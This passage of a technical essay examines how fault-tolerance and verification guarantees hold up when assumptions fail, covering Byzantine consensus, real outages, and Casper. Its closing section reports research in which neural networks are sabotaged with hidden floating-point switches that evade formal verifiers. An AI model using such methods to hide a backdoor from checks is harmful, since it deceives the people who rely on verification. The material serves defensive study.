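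The name comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. The lieutenants can tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 may face either of these cases:

| Traitor | Commander tells lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 tells lieutenant 1 | What lieutenant 1 must do |
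|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "He said retreat" | Attack, because the commander is loyal |
| Commander | "Attack" | "He said retreat" | The same as lieutenant 2 |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. But in the second case, lieutenant 2 is loyal. He has heard "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things.

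Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper gives the rigorous proof and also shows that adding more rounds of messages, even infinitely many, does not help.

The result for larger groups follows from the case of three generals. If some method let 3m nodes tolerate m faults, each of the three generals could simulate m of the nodes. A single traitor would then control at most m nodes, so the method would let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

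With four generals, one extra exchange is enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the other two each have at least two correct values. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same three values, so they make the same choice.

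Requiring approximate rather than exact agreement does not reduce the number of nodes needed. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only need to attack within 10 minutes of each other, and within 10 minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. Suppose three generals could do this despite one traitor. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who obtained a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who obtained 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was undecided. Two loyal lieutenants would always make the same decision, because their times would be at most 10 minutes apart. This would give exact agreement, which is impossible for three generals with one traitor. Approximate agreement must therefore be impossible for them as well.

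### Signed messages

The traitors succeed because they can misreport what others said. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, lieutenant 2 can no longer claim that a loyal commander ordered a retreat, because he has no signed order to show. A treacherous commander can still sign two different orders. But once the lieutenants exchange them, both have the same two orders and know the commander is the traitor, so they can apply the same rule, such as "retreat if the orders conflict".

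Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures allow agreement with any number of traitors. But the note on the 1980 paper gives a minimum of 2m + 1 processors for m faults, probably because a reliable computer system usually ends with a majority vote on the results, which the working processors have to win.

Signatures add the assumption that no one can forge them. Pease and colleagues point out that if faults are random errors, any code that scrambles the data suitably is enough to satisfy this assumption, but malicious faults require cryptography. The proof also assumes that a node can tell when a message is missing. If network delays are unpredictable, nodes cannot distinguish a silent node from a slow one, and 3m + 1 nodes are again required, even with signatures.

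### Quorums and the second fault

Many consensus protocols for such networks use quorums. A quorum is a group of nodes large enough for its votes to settle a decision. If there are n nodes and a quorum needs q votes, any two quorums share at least 2q − n nodes. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

1. Up to f faulty nodes may never vote, so q can be at most n − f.
2. Any two quorums must share at least one honest node, so 2q − n must be greater than f.

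Any two sets of n − f nodes share at least 2(n − f) − n nodes. Requiring this overlap to be larger than f gives 2(n − f) − n > f, or n > 3f. Pease and colleagues' proof already contains a similar count of the overlap between two sets of nodes.

For f = 1, the smallest system has four nodes and quorums of three, and any two quorums share at least two nodes. Suppose an account holds €100 and two payments of €100 each, X and Y, arrive together. The nodes A, B, C and D must decide which came first. An honest node votes for only one payment and accepts a payment once it has seen three votes for it, including its own. Node A, the current leader, is faulty and tells C that X came first and D that Y came first.

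| Node | Only A is faulty | A and B are both faulty |
|---|---|---|
| C | Sees votes for X from A, B and C, and accepts X | Sees votes for X from A, B and C, and accepts X |
| D | Sees votes for Y from A and D only, and waits | Sees votes for Y from A, B and D, and accepts Y |

In both columns, the quorum for X is A, B and C, and a quorum for Y would need A, B and D. An honest B votes once, so only one of the two quorums can form. A faulty B votes for X in its messages to C and for Y in its messages to D, so both quorums form and the bank pays out €200 from an account with €100. Real protocols add a second round of votes so that decisions survive a change of leader, but if A and B are both faulty, they can send conflicting votes in both rounds.

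The degradation function has g(1) = 0, but g(2) is unbounded because A and B can repeat the deception with every transaction. The nodes do not pass through an intermediate stage of slight disagreement. If A and B had crashed instead, C and D could not have formed a quorum, and the service would have stopped without a false payment. Some protocols have weaker guarantees for such cases, but the standard theorem covers neither case.

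### How likely is one fault too many?

A guarantee that holds for up to f faults is only as useful as the probability that no more than f occur. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, criticize consensus protocols for offering "all-or-nothing" guarantees when the number of faults can always exceed f. They calculate the probability that a system is safe and live from each node's probability of failure.

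Suppose each of four nodes independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. The probability that two or more are faulty is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

The 6 is the number of pairs among four nodes, and the 4 is the number of groups of three. The last column of the table adds a shared cause, such as a bad software update, that has a probability of 0.001 and makes every node faulty at once.

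| Nodes | Faults tolerated | Probability of more, independent failures only | Probability of more, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.00059 | 0.00159 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.000034 | 0.00103 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.00100 |

Going from four nodes to seven cuts the independent risk by a factor of about 17, but the total risk by only about a third. Adding more nodes can never bring the total below 0.001. As with the cooling system's backup pump, most of the benefit depends on the parts failing for different reasons. Frank and colleagues assume independence in their calculations, though they stress that real faults cluster around software updates, unexpected workloads and newly discovered security flaws. They describe modelling these correlations as an open problem.

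Their method also distinguishes between systems with the same fault count. Four nodes with quorums of three and five nodes with quorums of four both tolerate one fault in the usual sense. But in the larger system any two quorums share three nodes, so conflicting decisions require three faulty nodes. If each node fails independently with a probability of 1%, this makes a safety failure about 60 times less likely. The larger system is somewhat more likely to stop, with the probability rising from 0.06% to 0.1%, because any two silent nodes out of five are enough to block every quorum.

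These figures treat every faulty node as Byzantine, which is pessimistic for most data centres. Frank and colleagues give a rate of about 0.01% for processor errors that silently corrupt results at Google, compared with an annual failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults. If each of four nodes independently had a 0.01% chance of such an error, the chance of two or more errors would be about 1 in 17 million. A bug in software that all four nodes run could easily be more likely.

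### Cloudflare, November 2020

A fault count also assumes that each node is either working or faulty. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes an outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, that began with a fault fitting neither category.

Cloudflare kept coordination data in etcd, a database that uses the Raft consensus protocol. Raft is designed to tolerate crashes, and crashed nodes do not vote twice, so any two quorums need to share only one node. Three nodes with quorums of two can therefore tolerate one crash.

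On 2 November 2020, a network switch failed partially. It dropped some of the traffic between node 1 and node 3, the leader, while node 2 could still communicate with both. Node 1 treated the leader as failed, called an election and voted for itself. Node 2 voted for node 3. The vote tied, so node 1 called another election, and so on. Raft blocks all writes during an election, so the database was read-only until the switch recovered, six minutes after it had failed.

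No nodes crashed, and nodes 2 and 3 formed a majority that could communicate the whole time. The assumption that a node is either available or unavailable failed, because node 1 was available to node 2 but not to node 3.

The six-minute fault led to an outage of 6 hours and 33 minutes. While etcd was read-only, two groups of databases could not report that their primary copies were healthy, so the management system automatically promoted replacements. A defect in that system then forced it to rebuild all the other copies. One of the databases handled logins and was overloaded without its other copies. At times, only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded, and the customer dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual. Most of the damage came from the rebuilding defect, which the failed elections had triggered.

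Lianza and Snook originally called the fault Byzantine, but in a postscript they accept the criticism that it was an omission fault, in which messages go missing but no node sends false ones. A protocol can tolerate omission faults without the extra nodes that Byzantine faults require. Cloudflare's *Introducing Meerkat* presents an experimental consensus service that stays available when a single link degrades, though it does not handle Byzantine faults.

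### Holesky, February 2025

Ethereum is a public blockchain whose validators put down deposits and vote on checkpoints in the chain. A checkpoint is justified once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it, and it normally becomes final one step later. Any two such majorities share at least a third of the deposits, so conflicting checkpoints can become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits break the voting rules. The protocol takes away money from validators who do this. Seri-Levi, in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, gives the figure as two-thirds, but the overlap guarantees only one-third.

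On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Every validator relies on an execution client, a program that checks whether transactions are valid. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams that write these clients had not set the correct address for validator deposits. Beiko and Havel's *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (2025) explains that some clients used the main network's address and others had no specific setting.

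The clients Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block on the Holesky testnet. Validators with more than two-thirds of the deposits were running one of these clients, so the block became part of a justified checkpoint. According to EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report*, the invalid chain never became final.

Developers found the error within an hour and soon released corrected clients, but the votes for the invalid chain remained. Validators normally ignore any block that does not descend from the latest justified checkpoint, so even corrected validators had trouble joining the valid chain. Those that had voted for the invalid chain also risked penalties for inconsistent voting if they switched. Operators coordinated an attempt to switch anyway, with the protections against such votes turned off, but did not reach the necessary two-thirds. Beiko and Havel report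 that the network reached finality again on 10 March, after two weeks, once operators had moved enough validators to the valid chain. Meanwhile, clients had to keep data they would normally discard. Seri-Levi describes disk use on some nodes growing from about 20 gigabytes to over a terabyte.

The Holesky validators that voted for an invalid block count as Byzantine, even though nobody attacked the network. Having many validators gave no protection because so many of them ran the same few programs. The team behind Lodestar, another Ethereum program, contributed about 6% of the eligible deposits, and ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* explains that all of the team's validators used Geth. For this kind of fault, those validators were effectively one node with 6% of the votes.

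Running several clients is supposed to prevent this. If the validators running faulty clients hold less than a third of the deposits, the others can still finalize the valid chain. But different teams can make the same mistake, as Littlewood and Rushby warned about reactor shutdown channels. For the upgrade, all five teams had to configure the same new setting, an address that was different on each network.

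### Stopping service without exceeding the threshold

In both incidents, an assumption failed, but a system can also become useless while the number of faulty nodes stays within the threshold. Clement, Marchetti and colleagues tested four well-known Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (2009). The table gives throughput in operations per second, taken from their conference slides. A replica is a server that holds a copy of the data, and "n/a" means they gave no figure.

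| Protocol | No faults | Faulty client | Flood of client messages | Faulty leader | Faulty replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | Crash | 1,000 | 250 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | Crash | n/a | 19,000 |
| HQ | 15,000 | n/a | 4,500 | n/a | Crash |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | Crash | Crash | 0 |

The threshold f counts only faulty servers, not faulty clients, which are users of the service. With no faulty servers, a single client stopped three of the four systems by sending a carefully designed series of requests. One faulty server, which these protocols are meant to tolerate, reduced PBFT to 0.4% of its normal speed.

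Part of the explanation is that liveness has no deadline, so a protocol that takes an hour over each transaction still satisfies it. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Prime* about protocols that are "correct" in the traditional sense but that faulty processors can make extremely slow, and they consider such systems of limited practical use against attackers. The proof also covers only the protocol, so the program that implements it may still crash by mishandling a rare case that the protocol handles correctly.

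Lianza and Snook defend Raft by arguing that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to implement correctly. Clement and colleagues instead designed a Byzantine-tolerant system, Aardvark, to keep working at a useful speed during faults. Its peak throughput was about 38,700 operations per second, roughly 60% of Zyzzyva's, and a faulty client did not reduce it.

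## What distributed protocols can still promise beyond the threshold

A standard consensus protocol guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail, but designers can make a protocol keep weaker guarantees when that happens. They did this first for late messages and later for more faulty nodes than the threshold allows.

### When messages arrive late

Suppose the network eventually delivers every message, but with no limit on the delay. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one node might crash.

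In their proof, each node starts with a 0 or a 1, and the nodes must agree on one of these values. Suppose the starting values always settled the outcome. If we went from a combination that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, one node at a time, changing a single node's value would at some point flip the outcome. But if that node crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot know which value it had, so they must decide the same way in both cases. Some combination of starting values therefore leaves the outcome open.

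The rest of the proof shows that the network can deliver messages in an order that keeps the outcome open forever, even though every message arrives and no node crashes. The nodes fail to decide because a crash is possible and they cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one.

Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for weaker requirements such as reaching a decision with probability 1, rather than concluding that consensus is impossible in practice.

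*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines one version of partial synchrony in which messages arrive within a known time limit, but only from some unknown moment on. Its protocols reach a decision once the limit holds, and working nodes never disagree, however late the messages are.

Any protocol that solves consensus under this assumption must keep the nodes consistent even if the limit never holds. This is because, as with the dining philosophers' scheduler, the assumption might still come true after a safety failure. If the network became reliable just after the nodes disagreed, the protocol would have failed even though its assumption held.

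*Indulgent Algorithms* (Guerraoui, 2000) calls algorithms of this kind indulgent. They may use guesses about which nodes have crashed, but wrong guesses can only delay a decision. If a protocol needs at most L seconds on a reliable network, and messages are late for the first e seconds, the nodes decide within e + L seconds. The delay therefore adds e seconds to the guaranteed waiting time and does not affect consistency.

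Indulgent protocols need more nodes to tolerate the same number of crashes. Guerraoui and Raynal state in *The Information Structure of Indulgent Consensus* that fewer than half of the nodes may crash in such protocols, whereas Dwork and colleagues list protocols that tolerate any number of crashes in networks with a permanent, known time limit.

Guerraoui and Lynch prove in *A General Characterization of Indulgence* that some problems, including the Byzantine generals problem, have no indulgent solution, even if only one process can fail and only before the start. In that problem, lieutenants who receive no order must eventually act without one. If the commander was loyal and his message was only slow, they have disobeyed him.

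### Choosing the size of a quorum

The number of faulty nodes a protocol tolerates depends on how many votes it needs for a decision. With n nodes and quorums of q, any two quorums share at least 2q − n nodes. Conflicting decisions are impossible while fewer than 2q − n nodes are faulty, and progress can continue while at most n − q are. The table gives both limits for ten nodes.

| Quorum | Faults tolerated for consistency | Faults tolerated for progress |
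|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Each additional vote required for a quorum lets the system tolerate two more faulty nodes without losing consistency, but one fewer without losing the ability to make progress. In a ten-node system where each node independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, raising the quorum from 7 to 9 increases the probability that faulty nodes can stop the service from about 0.0002% to 0.43%.

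Nodes can also agree on the wrong value. *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* (Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang, 2021) adds a fault limit for validity, the guarantee that if all honest nodes start with the same value, they decide on it. By the paper's formula, a ten-node system that tolerates 7 faults for consistency and 1 for progress can tolerate at most 4 for validity.

The limits can also depend on whether the network delivers messages on time. Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, set separate limits for consistency and progress in each case. One of their protocols keeps making progress with up to a third of the nodes faulty, whether or not messages are timely. It stays consistent with up to a third faulty when messages are late, and up to two-thirds when they are timely.

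Timely messages help because nodes can wait to compare votes before they accept a decision. In the bank with four nodes, A and B voted for payment X in messages to C and for payment Y in messages to D. If C and D compared votes before accepting, they would see that A and B had voted for both payments, and neither would accept a payment.

In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2025) study clients, who read a protocol's decisions but do not vote. Suppose the protocol must keep working when 30% of the voting nodes are faulty. The other 70% must then be able to convince a client on their own, so if those 70% are faulty, they can show two clients different histories. If clients only listen, the share of faulty nodes the protocol can tolerate while still making decisions and the share it can tolerate while keeping clients' histories consistent must therefore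 add up to less than 100%.

If clients also forward what they receive, a protocol can stay consistent with 99% of nodes faulty and keep making progress with 49% faulty, even when clients are sometimes offline. These figures require a permanent, known limit on message delays. If the limit holds only from some unknown moment on, whether clients forward messages or stay online doesn't change how many faulty nodes a protocol can tolerate.

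A designer can also count different kinds of faults separately. *Orcaella* (2026) presents a protocol that needs 5f + 3c + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine faults and c crashes. Tolerating one Byzantine fault and two crashes takes 12 nodes, compared with 16 if the designer treats all three faults as Byzantine.

### Separate histories instead of arbitrary answers

*Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) describes BFT2F, an extension of the PBFT protocol designed for cases where too many servers are faulty for ordinary consistency. BFT2F runs on 3f + 1 servers and gives the same guarantees as PBFT when up to f of them are faulty. When between f + 1 and 2f are faulty, it may stop, but if it continues, it limits how the faulty servers can deceive clients.

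Beyond the threshold, a protocol can promise at most a weaker form of fork consistency. Under fork consistency, faulty servers can show two groups of clients different histories, but each history contains only genuine requests, and each client sees its own earlier operations. Once two histories have diverged, no later operation by an honest client can appear in both. So if two clients can see each other's latest operations, they can conclude that their histories were identical up to that point.

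Full fork consistency requires clients to send at least two messages per operation, and a client that crashes between them can block the system. BFT2F uses one message per operation and guarantees the weaker fork* consistency, under which at most one operation from each honest client can appear in both histories after they diverge.

To enforce this, each server keeps a digest, a short code computed from all its past operations in order. A client attaches the digest from its last accepted result to its next request, and an honest server ignores the request if it last sent that client a different digest. The client accepts a result only if 2f + 1 servers report the same result and digest. If at most 2f servers are faulty, at least one of the servers reporting that result is honest.

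How much this helps depends on the application. Li and Mazières consider three systems with four servers, two of them compromised:

- **Door locks.** With PBFT, an attacker can open any door on a campus without leaving a record. With BFT2F, he may keep access that administrators have tried to revoke, but he cannot enter new rooms, and at least one honest server records each entry.
- **A bank.** An attacker with $1,000 can withdraw it once in each history. With fork* consistency, he can instead withdraw it in one history and deposit it in the other so that both record the deposit. He can then withdraw $1,000 from the first and $2,000 from the second, and ends up with $3,000.
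- **Railway signals.** If each history covers only half the trains, the signals could still cause a collision.

For the railway, they suggest that a trusted device increment a counter every few seconds, so that trains can sound an alarm if it stops. This limits how long a split can go unnoticed, though fork* consistency doubles that time because the same increment may appear in both histories.

### Proving who broke the rules

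A protocol can also make it possible to identify the nodes that caused a conflict. Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, call this accountable safety. As on Holesky, Casper's validators put down deposits and vote on checkpoints. Each vote links a source checkpoint to a later target, and Casper has two rules:

1. A validator must not cast two different votes for targets at the same height, which is the checkpoint's position in the chain.
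2. A validator must not cast a vote that spans another of its votes. For example, it must not vote for both a link from height 2 to 5 and one from height 3 to 4.

Suppose a checkpoint at height 3 becomes final, which requires validators with two-thirds of the deposits to vote for a link from it to a checkpoint at height 4. For a conflicting checkpoint at height 6 to become final on another branch, a chain of links with two-thirds support must lead to it. If one of these links ends at height 3 or 4, everyone who voted for links ending at that height on both branches broke the first rule. Otherwise, some link must jump over both heights, perhaps from 2 to 5, and everyone who voted for both that link and the link from 3 to 4 broke the second rule. In either case, because each link has two-thirds support, the validators who broke the rule hold at least a third of the deposits.

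"If less than a third of the stake breaks a rule, no conflict occurs" is logically equivalent to "if a conflict occurs, at least a third of the stake broke a rule". The ordinary safety theorem therefore implies that any conflict has offenders. Casper adds a way to identify them, because two signed votes are enough to prove an offence. Anyone can submit this evidence and receive a small fee, and the protocol takes the offender's whole deposit. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) reports that researchers have checked the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

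Protocol forensics studies more generally which faulty nodes can be identified after a conflict, and what evidence is needed. In the bank example, C has votes for X from A and B, and D has their votes for Y. Both sets are needed to show that A and B voted twice. With ten nodes, two conflicting quorums of 7 in the same round identify at least four offenders, and quorums of 9 identify at least eight.

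This works only if the votes have digital signatures. Some protocols instead use faster codes based on a secret that the sender and receiver share, and C could have used that secret to forge the code on A's vote. Votes from different rounds are harder to use as evidence, because an honest node may have a good reason to change its vote. The protocol needs a rule like Casper's second one to distinguish legitimate changes from offences.

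Identifying the offenders doesn't undo the loss. If the deposits total €30 million, a conflict costs the attackers at least €10 million, but they can still gain up to €5 million by using it to spend €15 million twice. Buterin and Griffith describe a fee for whoever reports the offence, but no compensation for a merchant who has already shipped the goods. The penalty can also fall on validators who attacked nobody, which some on Holesky feared when they tried to leave the invalid chain.

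The penalty also adds assumptions. Validators who have withdrawn their deposits could sign a conflicting version of old history without penalty. Casper therefore delays withdrawals by about four months and relies on clients checking the chain every month or two. Attackers who control block production may also keep evidence of violations out of the chain. Honest validators would then have to start a competing branch by hand, and Buterin and Griffith leave the exact recovery method as an open problem.

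### Restoring progress at the expense of safety

If validators holding more than a third of the stake stop voting, Casper cannot finalize anything. Their silence does not prove misconduct, since they may only have slow connections. Buterin and Griffith therefore propose an inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the deposits of validators that do not vote.

Suppose validators holding 40 of 100 deposited units stop voting and lose 1% of their remaining deposits in each voting period. After 29 periods, their deposits have fallen to just under 30 units. The active validators' 60 units are then just over two-thirds of the total, so they can finalize checkpoints again.

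However, the protocol can't distinguish a broken network connection from validators that have gone offline. If the break splits the validators into two equal halves, neither half receives the other's votes. After 69 periods at the same rate, each half has a two-thirds majority on its own branch, and the two can finalize conflicting checkpoints although no validator has broken a rule. The leak therefore makes Casper's consistency depend on the connection returning in time, whereas without the leak it survives delays of any length.

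### Steps instead of a gradual decline

The table compares these designs for ten nodes, with equal deposits in Casper and no inactivity leak.

| Design | Up to 3 faults | 4 to 6 faults | 7 or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard protocol, quorums of 7 | Consistency and progress | Nothing | Nothing |
| Quorums of 9 | Consistency, and progress with at most 1 fault | Consistency | Consistency with 7, nothing beyond |
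| Momose and Ren's example | Consistency and progress | Consistency if messages are timely | Nothing |
| BFT2F | Consistency and progress | Fork* consistency | Nothing |
| Casper | Consistency and progress | Evidence against at least 4 validators if a conflict occurs | The same |

The guarantees weaken in steps, as in Herlihy and Wing's relaxation lattice, with a different specification for each range of faults. Whether a step is small depends on how one measures the loss. In BFT2F, clients keep most of their guaranteed properties after the fourth fault, but that fault may be enough to let an attacker withdraw more than his account contains. If his balance is large, the bank's loss is large too, so the guarantee is still brittle at that point when measured in money.

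Most of these designs give up progress first, which makes them fail-safe. That suits a bank, where a delayed payment usually does less harm than a false one, but works less well for other systems. Cloudflare's database stopped accepting writes for six minutes, and the resulting outage lasted more than six hours.

An ambulance service might prefer sending two ambulances to the same address to sending none. Sridhar and colleagues also give a protocol for services with this priority. If messages arrive on time and clients forward them, the protocol keeps making progress with up to 99% of the voting nodes faulty, but guarantees consistency only up to 49%.

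## Does a small failed assumption void a safety guarantee?

A protocol keeps part of its promise beyond the threshold only if someone has proved an additional theorem. Many verified systems have only the original conditional guarantee, and a sceptic can dismiss it with a short argument:

1. The guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe".
2. Every real environment breaks at least one assumption to some degree.
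3. Nothing follows from an implication whose condition is false.
4. The proof therefore gives no information about the deployed system.

The first step is true. Even an input-to-state stability theorem, which covers disturbances of every size, assumes an equation for the system. The second and third steps are only partly true.

### Does some assumption always fail?

An assumption that a quantity has an exact value is almost certainly false. No room loses heat at exactly the rate in the model, and no computer calculates with unlimited precision. But an assumption that only sets a limit can be exactly true, because the designer can include a margin. If the strongest gust on a flight is 12 metres per second, then "gusts never exceed 15 metres per second" holds on that flight. Yes-or-no assumptions, such as "no nonce is repeated", can also hold exactly. An encryption device that takes its nonces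 from a counter never repeats one until the counter runs out.

The failed assumption may also be one that the guarantee doesn't need. Suppose an engineer builds the arbiter so that its two grant signals can never be on together. The arbiter then satisfies exclusion whether or not the bus is locked. If she proves each guarantee separately, using only the assumptions it needs, her theorem about exclusion still applies after a locked step. A single theorem covering all the guarantees would not apply, because even one locked step makes its condition false.

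However, a system can also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, which they report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

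| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
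| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Some of these bugs turned a small violation into a serious failure. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single duplicated message could make a server reapply an old update and overwrite newer data.

Other bugs caused failures only past thresholds that were not in any theorem. In Verdi, a server that had been offline for about 200 requests could crash when catching up, because the list of missing requests did not fit into its buffer. A lag of about 2,500 requests could stop other servers from answering clients. Even with both problems fixed, a lag of more than 500,000 requests crashed the leader, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and the proof did not cover memory use.

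Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the three verified systems, although they searched for them specifically, while mature unverified systems have many. This is evidence that a proof keeps some of its value when an assumption fails. The evidence is limited, since the three systems were research prototypes and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. But IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no bugs in its shim layer.

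The faulty interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so they are practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One technique is to damage a program deliberately and see whether it still passes verification. IronFleet still passed after they changed seven lines to switch off its protection against duplicate requests. The developers replied that they already knew about this gap in the specification.

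### What a proof contains besides its theorem

The third step is correct if we know only the statement "If A, then G", because that statement and "not A" together imply nothing about G. But the proof of "If A, then G" usually contains more information than the statement does.

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has to deliver a parcel 6 kilometres away. Its battery lasts 30 minutes. The theorem is that the drone arrives before the battery is empty if the headwind never exceeds 10 metres per second. The proof has three steps:

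1. The drone's speed over the ground is at least 15 − 10 = 5 metres per second.
2. The flight therefore takes at most 6,000/5 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.
3. The battery lasts longer than that.

If the headwind reaches 11 metres per second, the theorem no longer applies. But the same proof steps give a ground speed of at least 4 metres per second and a flight of at most 25 minutes, so the drone still arrives. The proof works for any headwind limit up to about 11.6 metres per second, but fails at 12, where the flight could take 33 minutes.

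The proof also helps in assessing brief violations. A headwind of 20 metres per second for 10 seconds pushes the drone back 50 metres when it should have advanced at least 50. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs 20 extra seconds to make up the 100-metre difference, and the battery has 10 minutes to spare.

An engineer can put this information into the theorem from the start: if the headwind never exceeds w, and w is below 15, the flight takes at most 6,000/(15 − w) seconds. A headwind of 11 satisfies this theorem's condition, so the sceptic's argument no longer applies. The bounds on a degradation function are theorems of this kind.

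This reply works only if the proof tolerates some error in its assumptions and someone has worked out how much. That tolerance can be too small to be useful. For example, some of Doyle's optimal controllers become unstable when an actuator is 0.02% too strong.

### When someone chooses the violation

An attacker, unlike the wind, looks for the drone's weakest point. Neural networks are a good test case because most proofs about them assume exact arithmetic, while almost every computer that runs them rounds its results.

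The road-sign network's guarantee can hold despite rounding errors because it has slack. For images up to 0.4 units away, the 3-point lead of "stop" shrinks by at most 2.4 points, leaving at least 0.6. If rounding can change the lead by only a millionth of a point, the label cannot change.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to make rounding alone change the label a network gives an image. They used a complete verifier, which is supposed to give a definite answer for every image. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it, found the image within the certified distance that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to that image.

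They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, with five common ways of running the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that received a different label although the verifier had ruled this out. The fastest way of running the network, which also had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the difference covers the rounding error. An attacker who also designs the network can make the effect of rounding much larger.

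*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that such an attacker can build a hidden switch into a network that makes it give wrong labels. The switch uses a sum whose result depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged because the format has no room for the extra digit, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

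One of the researchers' networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies on a single type of graphics processor, depending on whether it processed images ten at a time or one at a time. The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups against several such networks. All ten missed the switch that depended on precision and the best-hidden switch that depended on the order of addition, though none of the eight environments in the study triggered the second one.

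Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. That would still be progress, because an operator can fix the order of operations but cannot make a computer calculate with unlimited precision.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared ordinary networks with sabotaged ones. The certifier was itself formally verified, but it assumed that the networks used exact arithmetic. To sabotage a network, Murray added a huge number to some of its internal values and subtracted its effect later. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer it makes the rounding errors about a million times as large. The table shows how many certificates a search proved false at the standard radius for each network.

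| Test images | Radius | Ordinary network | Sabotaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | None found | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing | 0.25 | None found | 204 (2.5%) |
| Small photographs | 0.141 | None found | 370 (7.9%) |

The sabotaged digit network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it. Murray found false certificates for the ordinary networks too, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

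The sceptic's argument therefore fails in practice for the ordinary networks, because their slack was much larger than their rounding errors. But the original certifier never measured those errors, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of network. Murray solves this by proving a limit on the effect of rounding for every image within the radius and adding it to the check. In the road-sign example, the lead of 3 points must exceed 2.4 plus that limit, so the check passes if the limit is a millionth but fails if it is 1.

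Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. It rejected few valid certificates except on the photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. The theorem still assumes that the computer follows standard rounding rules, and the certifier used in the experiments was an unverified program.

*TAO* (2025) also replaces exact arithmetic with tolerances, in order to check that someone else's computer has run a network correctly. Some of these tolerances come from measured errors rather than proofs, so they are weaker evidence against an attacker.

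Optimization can have a similar effect without any attacker, as when the warehouse robot's policy favoured the wet ramp because the model underestimated the danger there.

### Premises that fail outright

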